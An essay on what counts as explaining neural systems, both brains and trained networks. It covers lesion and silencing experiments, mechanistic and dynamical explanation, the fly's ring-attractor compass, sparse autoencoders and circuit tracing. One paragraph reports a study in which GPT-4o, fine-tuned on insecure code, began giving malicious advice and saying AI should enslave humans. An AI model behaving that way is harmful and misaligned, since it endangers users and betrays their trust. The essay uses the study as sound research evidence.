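The obvious remedy is to intervene on two parts at once, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. The video game chip that Jonas and Kording studied has 3,510 transistors, which form about 6.2 million pairs. A fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 10 billion. Some behaviours may also depend on three or more parts.

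### Sufficient given what?

About 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase "necessary and sufficient", according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, want biologists to stop using it. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because every square has them and every shape that has them is a square. Biologists call the fruit fly gene eyeless necessary and sufficient for the retina, although a retina also needs other genes. The Yoshiharas recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead or, better still, a full statement of what an experiment can and can't show.

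Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that "necessary and sufficient" is shorthand for the results of two experiments. They argue that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work on its own. They are right that changing the vocabulary would settle little. But they concede that the phrase is ambiguous when scientists manipulate a population of neurons, because silencing the population may stop a behaviour through some of the cells while stimulating it starts the behaviour through others. No single cell would then have to be both necessary and sufficient.

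Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study* that sufficiency is always conditional, and that neuroscientists should spend their time finding out the conditions. A mouse can't cry without lungs and vocal cords, which everyone takes for granted. But the cry also depends on the state of all the circuits between the stimulated cells and the throat. Chemical signals can change that state drastically, and the experimenter seldom measures it. A slightly different set-up in another laboratory may put those circuits in a different state and produce the opposite result.

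Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, thinks that we learn more from these experiments about the experimenter than about the animal. If activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, we have learned that activating it is enough to cause a chase. We may still have no idea why cats chase mice when nobody is stimulating them.

This objection is convincing against a single on-or-off result, but less so against Woodward, who asks for a pattern of dependence. A single result is only a small part of that pattern. Someone who knows only that a switch turns on a lamp can explain very little about the lamp. She can explain more if she also knows how its brightness varies with the voltage and what happens when she replaces the bulb.

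### Should behaviour come first?

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that scientists should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for the neurons behind it. They borrow Marr's remark that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Plucking a bird would show that feathers have something to do with flying. But bats fly without feathers, and one has to study flight to see what birds and bats have in common. Krakauer and colleagues use interventions to test causes, but look to behavioural work for understanding.

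Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers took this firing as a sign that the monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that these researchers did no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Without such a test, stimulating or silencing mirror neurons couldn't settle the question, because nobody would know which change in behaviour to look for.

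The argument is strong for concepts like "understanding" or "attention", because researchers need a behavioural test for them before they can look for their causes. But it separates the study of behaviour from the study of circuits too sharply. The two-pathway example shows that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and only work on the circuits can reveal which one an animal has.

### Ruling out mere correlation

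The main argument for switching parts off and on is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Most of the brain activity that accompanies a behaviour could be like a speedometer's pointer, which tracks a car's speed without causing it. Anderson and Sternberg give two examples from elsewhere in biology. Cancer researchers spent decades studying changes in cells' membranes and internal skeletons before genetic tests identified the genes that turn cells cancerous. Researchers on the body's daily clock spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell with the time of day but were only readouts of the clock. Konopka and Benzer found a gene that was part of the clock itself.

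Anderson and Sternberg also explain why scientists need to test sufficiency as well as necessity. Removing either the petrol or the accelerator stops a car from moving. Pressing the accelerator harder makes the car go faster, but adding petrol to a half-full tank doesn't. Biologists call a part like the petrol "permissive" and a part like the accelerator "instructive". Anderson and Sternberg regard these tests as a first step. They quote James Watson, who said of a famous experiment on viruses that such experiments "show you where to look".

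### When the method changes the verdict

The distinction between permissive and instructive parts helps explain two troubling studies from Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed a precise routine of movements. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky had assumed, like nearly everyone in the field, that the motor cortex produces such learned movements. But when the researchers destroyed the motor cortex in trained rats, the routines survived. Rats that lost it before training failed to learn the task.

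Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, then briefly silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats with an injected drug. The drug affected a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had, yet the rats' performance collapsed. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted it. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of the injected rats, and ten days later the rat performed as well as ever. Brief silencing and permanent removal therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether the skill required the motor cortex, even in the same animal.

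To find out why, the researchers turned to zebra finches, because the brain circuits for birdsong are better known. An area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which scientists believe generates the timing of the song. Birds that had lost Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug instead, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug closer to HVC had no effect on the song, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

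Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where this worked, HVC's resting activity fell sharply at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour, though some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal without any relearning, and HVC's activity during singing returned to its old pattern. HVC's neurons probably need a certain amount of input to work, and when they lose Nif's input, they gradually adjust until they can work without it. In a simulated chain of neurons, such adjustments restored the activity.

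Nif therefore seems to enable singing rather than control it. Silencing Nif does spoil the song in the short term, but it would be wrong to infer that Nif stores or composes the song.

Anderson and Sternberg draw the opposite conclusion from the same studies. In the days or weeks after a lesion, other parts of the brain may take over, so a harmless lesion doesn't show that the lost part normally contributes nothing. Otchy and colleagues have a good answer to this for the finches, since HVC returned to its old pattern without practice. They had not identified the circuits that carry out the skill in the rats, so it was less clear whether other parts had taken over.

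The motor cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, both send signals to the striatum, which helps to control movement. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced one set of signals at a time in rats. Rats couldn't learn a movement skill without the signals from the motor cortex, but those that had already learned it performed normally. When the signals from the thalamus were silenced, trained rats lost the skill and couldn't relearn it.

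Whether the motor cortex appears necessary for a skilled movement depends on the task as well as the method. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that mice needed their cortex both to begin and to carry out a reach for a food pellet. The researchers suggest that reaching requires an animal to aim at an object, whereas the lever task mainly requires it to learn a time interval. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared sequences that rats had practised until they were automatic with sequences that followed external cues. They concluded that the motor cortex's role depended on how flexible the rats had to be.

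### How far silencing spreads

Silencing neurons with light can also silence their neighbours, although optogenetic experiments often assume it doesn't. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested eight ways of silencing mouse cortex in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*. Blue light fell to half its strength within 135 micrometres to the side of the beam, but the silencing spread about a millimetre, because neurons that stop firing also stop exciting the neurons around them. When the light went off, the cells typically fired more than usual for a while.

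In monkeys the effects were less uniform. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to suppress part of the primary visual cortex and recorded about 300 micrometres away. Of the affected cells there, 42.5 per cent became less active at every picture contrast, while the other 57.5 per cent became more active at some or all contrasts. The monkeys became consistently worse at detecting the pictures only when activity fell both at the target and around it. When the effects nearby were mixed, performance changed inconsistently, so an experimenter who recorded only at the target could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which cells mattered for detection.

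These findings make a single silencing experiment weaker evidence, but intervention is still useful. Li and colleagues and Andrei and colleagues discovered the side effects by intervening and measuring more than the behaviour, and other experimenters can do the same.

### Producing a chosen change

Some researchers want interventions to do more than stop or start a behaviour. Van Bree suggests that if we know how a system's parts interact, we should be able to change them so that the system produces output B instead of output A. By this standard, a finding that some brain region is necessary for memory is "premechanistic". It narrows down where and when the mechanism operates, but doesn't explain how the parts produce the memory. Where intervening is impossible or unethical, van Bree would accept predictions instead, provided they come from the proposed mechanism and not just from a correlation.

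Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, formalize a similar idea, starting from Lazebnik's standard that you understand a thing when you can fix it. They model a circuit as a set of connected nodes, each of which repeatedly computes a function of the values it receives. An intervention changes the function of one node at one moment. Anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered the circuit must supply a short computer program that, given a desired behaviour, finds a smallest set of interventions that produces it. The program has to be short so that it can't store a simulation of the whole circuit, and the set has to be as small as possible so that the program can't replace the circuit with a different one.

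The two pathways make a simple example. Let a and b be 1 when pathways A and B are active and 0 when they are not, and suppose the behaviour occurs when

a + b ≥ 1

With a threshold of 1, either pathway is enough to make the animal respond. A single intervention, raising the threshold to 2, makes it respond only when both are active. Someone who has only silenced and stimulated A would have no reason to look for a threshold.

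Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can meet their demand for every possible circuit. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This doesn't rule out success with particular circuits, and they work through several small ones, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

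The harder problem with control as a test is that people can achieve it by trial and error. A doctor might adjust an implanted electrode until a patient's symptoms ease without knowing why that setting works. Requiring a short program is meant to exclude such cases, but most claims of control in the laboratory or the clinic don't include one.

### Editing a network without understanding it

Trial and error is easy to automate in a trained network, because training adjusts the weights until the output is what the trainer wants. But researchers had hoped that finding where a network stores a fact would show them where to change it.

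Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked language models for facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the activations for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time, a method called causal tracing, and found that restoring those in the middle layers tended to bring the answer back. They later made a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome by editing weights in a middle layer.

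In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results. They could often change a fact by editing a layer far from where tracing had located it, and the tracing results did not help them choose the best layer for replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

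Simple arithmetic suggests how this can happen. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes it on. Suppose three layers contribute 0, 5 and 0, and the total of 5 stands for "Seattle". Tracing would correctly pick out the second layer, but an editor could change the total to 9 by adding 4 at any of the three. In a real network, later layers also react to what earlier ones add, so edits work better at some layers than others. Evidence about where a network gets a fact therefore need not show where someone can override it, or vice versa.

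Steering, which changes a network's activations while it runs, can require even less knowledge. A common method is to average the activations on texts that have some property, such as politeness, subtract the average on texts that lack it, and add the difference to the activations while the network writes. Researchers can do this without knowing how the network uses that difference. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of steering two language models towards chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered activations, and the features found by sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Writing a prompt requires no knowledge of a network's internals, so controlling a network's output is not enough to show that someone understands how it works.

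Control without understanding can also have unexpected side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The researchers had complete control over the training, and the model learned to write insecure code as intended. But it also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. A successful edit should count as evidence of understanding only if the researchers correctly predicted what else it would change.

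## Must a neural system come apart into pieces to be explained?

The side effects of a change are easier to predict in a system whose parts affect one another only weakly. A mechanic who replaces a car's radio does not expect the brakes to change. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) called such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact, but much less strongly than the elements inside each part do.

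### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Every minute, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles and changes the temperature of each by a fixed fraction of the difference between them:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
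|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.2 | – | 0.001 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.001 | – | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | – |

If the cubicles start at 30, 20, 12 and 8 degrees, after ten minutes both cubicles in room A are at about 25 degrees and both in room B are at about 10. The 15-degree gap between the rooms takes more than eleven hours to halve. Over a few minutes, the rooms barely affect each other. Over hours, they do affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. This simplification wouldn't work if the wall between the rooms let through as much heat as the partitions do.

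Simon uses a safe to show how much easier a problem becomes when people can solve it in pieces. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. Scientists save effort in a similar way when they can study one part of a system at a time.

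Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, because evolution can build a complex system much faster from parts that are already stable. He also admitted that there might be important systems without this structure that we fail to notice or understand. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought him a little optimistic, because the connections that cut across a system's parts are nonlinear and hard to predict. This concern applies to brains, because a neuron fires when its input passes a threshold, so even a weak connection can sometimes determine whether it fires.

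### From parts to mechanisms

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarises the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's account of how scientists look for a system's parts, and applies it to artificial networks. Researchers divide the system's task into simpler operations and its structure into physical components. They then try to match each operation to a component that carries it out, a step called localisation, and revise both divisions when the match fails. They may also recombine the pieces in a model to see whether it produces the behaviour.

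Locating an ability in the brain explains little if nobody has divided the task into parts. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that researchers often skip this step. For instance, they have attributed people's ability to work out what others are thinking to the right temporoparietal junction, because this brain area is active during such tasks. That locates the ability but doesn't explain what the area does or how. To explain how a car moves, by contrast, one would say that the engine turns fuel into motion, the transmission passes the motion on, and the wheels push against the road.

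*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition of the mechanisms that such explanations describe. Their organised parts and activities must lead regularly from a starting condition to a final one. At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases molecules of a chemical messenger, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on a second neuron, changing its voltage. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can describe one of those activities.

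### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

An animal has many parts that contribute nothing to a given behaviour. Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for identifying the parts that do contribute. A part is a component of the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person starts a mental task, but Craver doesn't count this rise as a component, because preventing it would not stop the person from doing the task.

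*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) describes the main objection. A worm's crawling consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so an experimenter can't change the crawling without also changing some of those parts directly, and therefore can't test whether the parts change as a result of the change in crawling.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, responded by changing the test. The experimenter now manipulates the input that starts the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. A roundworm backs up when something touches its head, and certain touch-sensitive neurons are components of the mechanism if the following all hold:

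- When the experimenter touches the head and the worm backs up, the neurons fire.
- When the experimenter silences the neurons and touches the head, the worm fails to back up or does so differently.
- When the experimenter stimulates the neurons without a touch, the worm backs up.
- The artificial changes in the neurons' activity are of the same kind and overlap in size with those that follow a real touch.

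The last condition is close to Kupfermann and Weiss's demand that experimenters fire a command neuron in its normal pattern.

Passing the new test shows that a part is a component, but a component can also fail it. Removing one kidney may not disturb the body's regulation of its fluids, because the other compensates. The bearing that holds a bicycle's pedal axle helps make the bicycle work, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bearing. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test therefore can't rule out any part, and that it turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary cause and effect. The second objection matters mainly to philosophers, but the first also affects experiments. If silencing a brain region has no effect, we can't tell from the test whether the region is irrelevant or has a backup.

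### An equation for two fingers

Many models in neuroscience are equations, and it is not always clear whether their terms refer to parts of anything. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it only redescribes the phenomenon. Ross also attributes to them the claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail.

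One of their test cases is a model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers in mirror image or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they start in parallel and speed up, their fingers slip into the mirror-image pattern at some point, whether they want them to or not. Speeding up from the mirror-image pattern causes no such switch. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation that Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, give as

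dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the difference in timing between the fingers, expressed as an angle. It is 0° in the mirror-image pattern and 180° in the parallel one. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

Suppose the fingers are slightly off the parallel pattern, at 170°. With a = 1 and b = 1, the right-hand side is about +0.51, so φ grows back towards 180°. With b = 0.1, it is about −0.11, so φ shrinks all the way to 0°, the mirror-image pattern. The parallel pattern becomes unstable when b/a drops below 1/4, while the mirror-image pattern is stable for any positive a and b.

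The equation reproduces the switch, but φ describes the fingers, and neither a nor b represents the strength of a synapse or the activity of a brain region. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the equation therefore describes the coordination without explaining it. The disc-and-ring model of a visual neuron could meet the standard if its two terms corresponded to real inputs that excite and inhibit the neuron.

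Philosophers including Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defend dynamical explanations, which use equations like this one to show how a system changes over time. According to Gervais, defenders often hold that these models explain because they predict a system's future states from regularities and earlier conditions. This view is close to Hempel's, and the flagpole example is a problem for it too.

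The finger equation describes what would happen if the person moved faster or slower, which is the kind of information Woodward requires of an explanation. This is a better defence of dynamical models than their ability to predict. Schmidt, Carello and Turvey reported in 1990 that the same switch occurs between two people who swing their legs while watching each other. No nerve connects the two people, so an explanation based only on the wiring between the two halves of one brain would miss what the cases have in common. However, although the equation explains why coordination switches, it does not explain how a nervous system coordinates movement. The equation alone gives no reason why b/a should fall with speed, and it does not predict how a particular brain injury would affect the movement.

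### Explanations that leave out the parts

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some models explain because they leave out details. As their input rises, neurons with different membrane channels can start firing in the same way. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of such neurons all reduce to one simple equation. This reduction explains why the differences between the neurons don't matter, which a longer list of each neuron's channels would not explain.

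Topological explanations appeal to the pattern of connections in a network. In a ring of 100 cells, each connected to the two nearest cells on either side, a signal takes 25 steps to reach the opposite side, but a single long connection can cut that to one. Small-world networks combine tightly connected neighbourhoods with short paths between them. The roundworm's nervous system is one, and Khalifa and colleagues report that researchers have used this to explain how efficiently it passes on information. The explanation would work for any network with the same pattern of connections, whatever its parts were made of.

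Chirimuuta's main example is a calculation called normalisation, in which a neuron's response to its own input is divided by the combined input to a group of neurons. In a simple version,

response = x / (s + total input)

where x is the neuron's own input and s is a constant. If s is 10 and two neurons receive 10 and 30, they respond with 0.2 and 0.6. If both inputs become ten times stronger, the responses rise only to about 0.24 and 0.73. Neurons can fire only so fast, and this calculation lets them handle a wide range of inputs without reaching their limit. It can also make their signals less redundant.

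Researchers have found normalisation in the visual cortex of mammals and in the fly's sense of smell, and different cellular processes can carry it out. Chirimuuta therefore argues that examining those processes does little to explain why the calculation is so common. Her explanation, which doesn't refer to the system's parts, is that normalisation encodes information efficiently.

### How mechanists reply

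Khalifa and colleagues divide the mechanists' replies into two strategies. Mechanists can deny that the rival account explains anything, as Kaplan and Craver do with the finger equation, or they can argue that it is an incomplete description of a mechanism. The second reply works well for the small-world explanation, because a mechanism is defined partly by how its parts are organised, and a pattern of connections is a kind of organisation.

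It works less well for efficient coding. Wajnerman Paz (2017) grants Chirimuuta some pluralism, but maintains that every explanation of this kind is at least partly mechanistic, and that anything it explains also has a purely mechanistic explanation. This may be true if we want to know how a neuron divides its input. But a complete description of the cell's chemistry would not tell us why the neuron divides rather than subtracts. That question is about what the division is good for, much like Marr's question about why a cash register adds.

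Brun's *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* compares several accounts of computational explanation and concludes that many, though not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations. Khalifa and colleagues think that a person understands a phenomenon better when she has more correct explanations of it and knows more about how they relate. On their view, the efficient-coding account and the cellular one need not compete. This seems right, but someone who had only the efficient-coding account would also need to know the system's parts to predict what would happen if a drug blocked one type of cell.

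### Deep networks as models of the visual system

The mapping requirement seems to rule out using an object-recognition network to explain vision, because nobody thinks that each of its units corresponds to a particular neuron. But Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that some of these networks are mechanistic models if we compare them with brains at the right level of abstraction.

Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to leave out biological detail but still be complete enough to run, so that it takes in images and produces behaviour. They also require researchers to match the model to a brain by the same principles used to match one animal's brain to another's. The neurons of two monkeys do not correspond one for one, yet neuroscientists treat the monkeys' visual areas as the same mechanism. Cao and Yamins think it would be unfair to ask for a closer match from a model.

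The main objection to the matching, raised by Colaço and colleagues, is that the weighted sums in encoding models are hard to interpret. Suppose one network has two units with activations p and q, and another has two with activations p + q and p − q. Any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second, so both networks predict the neurons equally well although their units do different things. Cao and Yamins could reply that two animals may differ in the same way. But then a good match supports claims only about whole layers or areas, not about their individual units.

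Even the match between layers and areas is in doubt. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment by Sexton and Love, who mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and tested how well it supported the network's categorisation. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when mapped to a late layer. If the network's stages corresponded to the brain's, this activity should have worked best in an early layer. Cao and Yamins give a reasonable account of what a mechanistic network model would be, but researchers still have to show that particular networks fit it.

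### The fly's compass

The fly's sense of direction is one of the clearest cases of a mathematical model matching real parts of a brain. Theorists had proposed the model, called a ring attractor, to explain cells in rodents that fire when the animal faces a particular way. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), activity in a direction system must be strong and consistent, move smoothly as the animal turns, and persist when there is nothing to see.

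For example, a ring of eight cells can do this. Each active cell sends an excitation of 1 to itself and to its two neighbours, and an inhibition of 0.5 to every cell, including itself. A cell is active if its total input is above zero. If cells 3, 4 and 5 are active, every cell receives an inhibition of 1.5. Cell 4 gets an excitation of 3, for a total of 1.5, and cells 3 and 5 each get 2, for a total of 0.5, so all three stay active. Cells 2 and 6 each get only 1, for a total of −0.5, so they stay silent, as do the rest.

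This "bump" of activity sustains itself and could sit anywhere on the ring, so its position can store a direction. Two separate bumps of this size could not last, because the inhibition would double to 3 and no cell would receive enough excitation to exceed it.

Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), looked for such a bump in fruit flies. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen that moved as it turned. They recorded from neurons whose branches divide a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, into wedges. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned.

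The bump seems to work as a compass rather than a picture of the scene. When the fly saw a scene with several features, there was still only one bump, about as wide as before. When the researchers suddenly moved a landmark, the bump followed. In complete darkness it tracked the fly's own turning, although errors built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the ring continued to represent its heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

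Seelig and Jayaraman called these results "suggestive of ring attractors". Kim and colleagues (2017) tested the idea by using light to activate neurons at a chosen place on the ring, which created a new bump there. The old bump disappeared, and the new one remained and moved naturally after the light went off. A network with local excitation and widespread inhibition should behave this way.

The model also requires a mechanism to move the bump when the fly turns in darkness. Work led by Turner-Evans (2017) showed how a second group of neurons does this. These neurons receive the bump's activity and send it back to the ring, shifted slightly to either side. When the fly turns, the neurons on one side become more active and move the bump in the matching direction. Researchers later traced the connections with electron microscopes and found these shifted loops, along with neurons that spread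 inhibition widely.

The compass meets most of the criteria discussed so far. The ring can hold a heading for half a minute without signals from landmarks or movement, so over short periods it behaves almost independently, like one of Simon's rooms. Turning the fly changes the cells' activity, and researchers can change the stored heading by manipulating that activity. Like the finger equation, the compass model is dynamical, with an angle as its main variable, but here researchers know which types of cell hold the angle and which change it. The model also meets de Regt's criterion, because anyone who understands it can foresee without calculating that weaker inhibition might allow several bumps.

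This success depended partly on luck. The theory requires the cells to be connected in a ring but not physically arranged in one, and the corresponding cells in mammals are not laid out in a circle. Researchers also had a theory to test before they looked. Jonas and Kording had no such theory for the chip, which made their task much harder.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network model of the fly's motion-vision system from its wiring diagram, without starting from a theory of how the circuit works. Each unit stands for a neuron of one of 64 types, and the connections follow the real ones. The diagram didn't give the cells' resting levels or response speeds, or the strengths of the various types of connection, so the researchers found values for these by training the network to detect motion in videos. They didn't fit the network to any recordings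 of neurons, yet its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to movement in a particular direction.

Because its units stand for known cells, this network meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement much better than an ordinary object-recognition network does. Unlike the compass, though, it has no short explanation. Researchers can use the network to choose which cells to study and to predict how they will respond, but they still have to work out how those cells detect motion.

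Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated over 125,000 neurons of the fly brain, giving them all the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and are needed for the fly to start feeding. A model this simple is unlikely to do as well on behaviours that depend on differences between cells.

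Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this limitation with pairs of artificial networks that had identical connections but differed in the properties of their individual units. They trained one network to imitate the other, adjusting only those properties, and found that the wiring often did little to determine the activity. For example, a cell that receives an input of 2 will fire if its threshold is 1 and stay silent if its threshold is 3, but the wiring diagram is the same in both cases. When they also used recordings from a small subset of units, the imitation could match the rest of the network too. Neuroscientists with a complete wiring diagram may therefore need recordings from only a small share of the cells, provided they choose those cells well.

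## What are the parts of a trained network?

Researchers who built models from the fly's wiring diagram could use neurons as the parts because anatomists had already sorted them into types. The obvious counterpart of a neuron in a trained network is the unit. In networks that process images, units sometimes make good parts.

### Curve detectors written by hand

One example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI rebuilt by hand in 2021. Rabiza presents their work as a case of Bechtel and Richardson's strategy for finding a system's parts. The researchers sorted the units of the first five layers into families, then traced which families feed the curve detectors. In their account, the earliest units detect small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine the lines and rough curves.

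They then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following this explanation. The handmade detectors responded to the same artificial pictures much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence for the explanation, because setting the weights by hand requires specifying every step. But the test covers only one family of units near the input of one network, and people already understood the geometry of curves.

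### More features than units

In language models, most units are harder to describe because each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction in activation space instead of a single unit.

Three features can share two units, for example. Suppose the features are French text, dates and recipes, and that each one sets the two activations as follows (activations can be negative in some parts of a network):

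| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These three directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows. A later unit checks for a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. If the text contains only a date, the check for dates gives about 1, and the checks for French and recipes each give −0.5. A unit that turns negative sums into zero removes the two false readings.

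If the text is French and contains a date, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for French and for dates each give only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once. Someone who recorded only from unit 1 would see it respond to all three features and couldn't tell dates from recipes.

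Larger networks can fit more features, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. In the artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder does this in four steps.

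1. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations, x, at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, z, one for each candidate feature. It multiplies x by a table of weights, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by z, together with a constant b:

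   x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

   loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second penalises the use of features, so training favours descriptions with few of them. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature.

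The penalty causes some error even when the directions are right. Suppose λ is 0.2 and x consists of one feature at strength 1. Setting z to 1 gives a perfect copy and a loss of 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19. Training will therefore settle on the less accurate copy. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead.

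In 2023, as Rabiza recounts, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to divide a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and units without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder with 73,728 features reproduced 85 per cent of the variation in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Even a modest error in one layer can make a model's predictions much worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a copy built from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its training.

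### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't explain how the features produce an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a language model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, so that they could trace this process.

In a transformer, attention layers move information from one word to another, and layers called multilayer perceptrons process the information at each word. The Anthropic researchers replaced the multilayer perceptrons with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they tested an 18-layer model on a set of predictions that excluded the easiest ones, the version with transcoders chose the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of cases.

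To study one particular answer, the researchers correct the substitute in two ways. They add back whatever error the transcoders make on that text, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on every other. The substitute then gives exactly the original output. The direct effect of one feature on another is now simple to calculate:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

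An attribution graph shows the features as points and the effects between them as arrows. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential points and arrows. This typically cuts the number of points by about nine-tenths and the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

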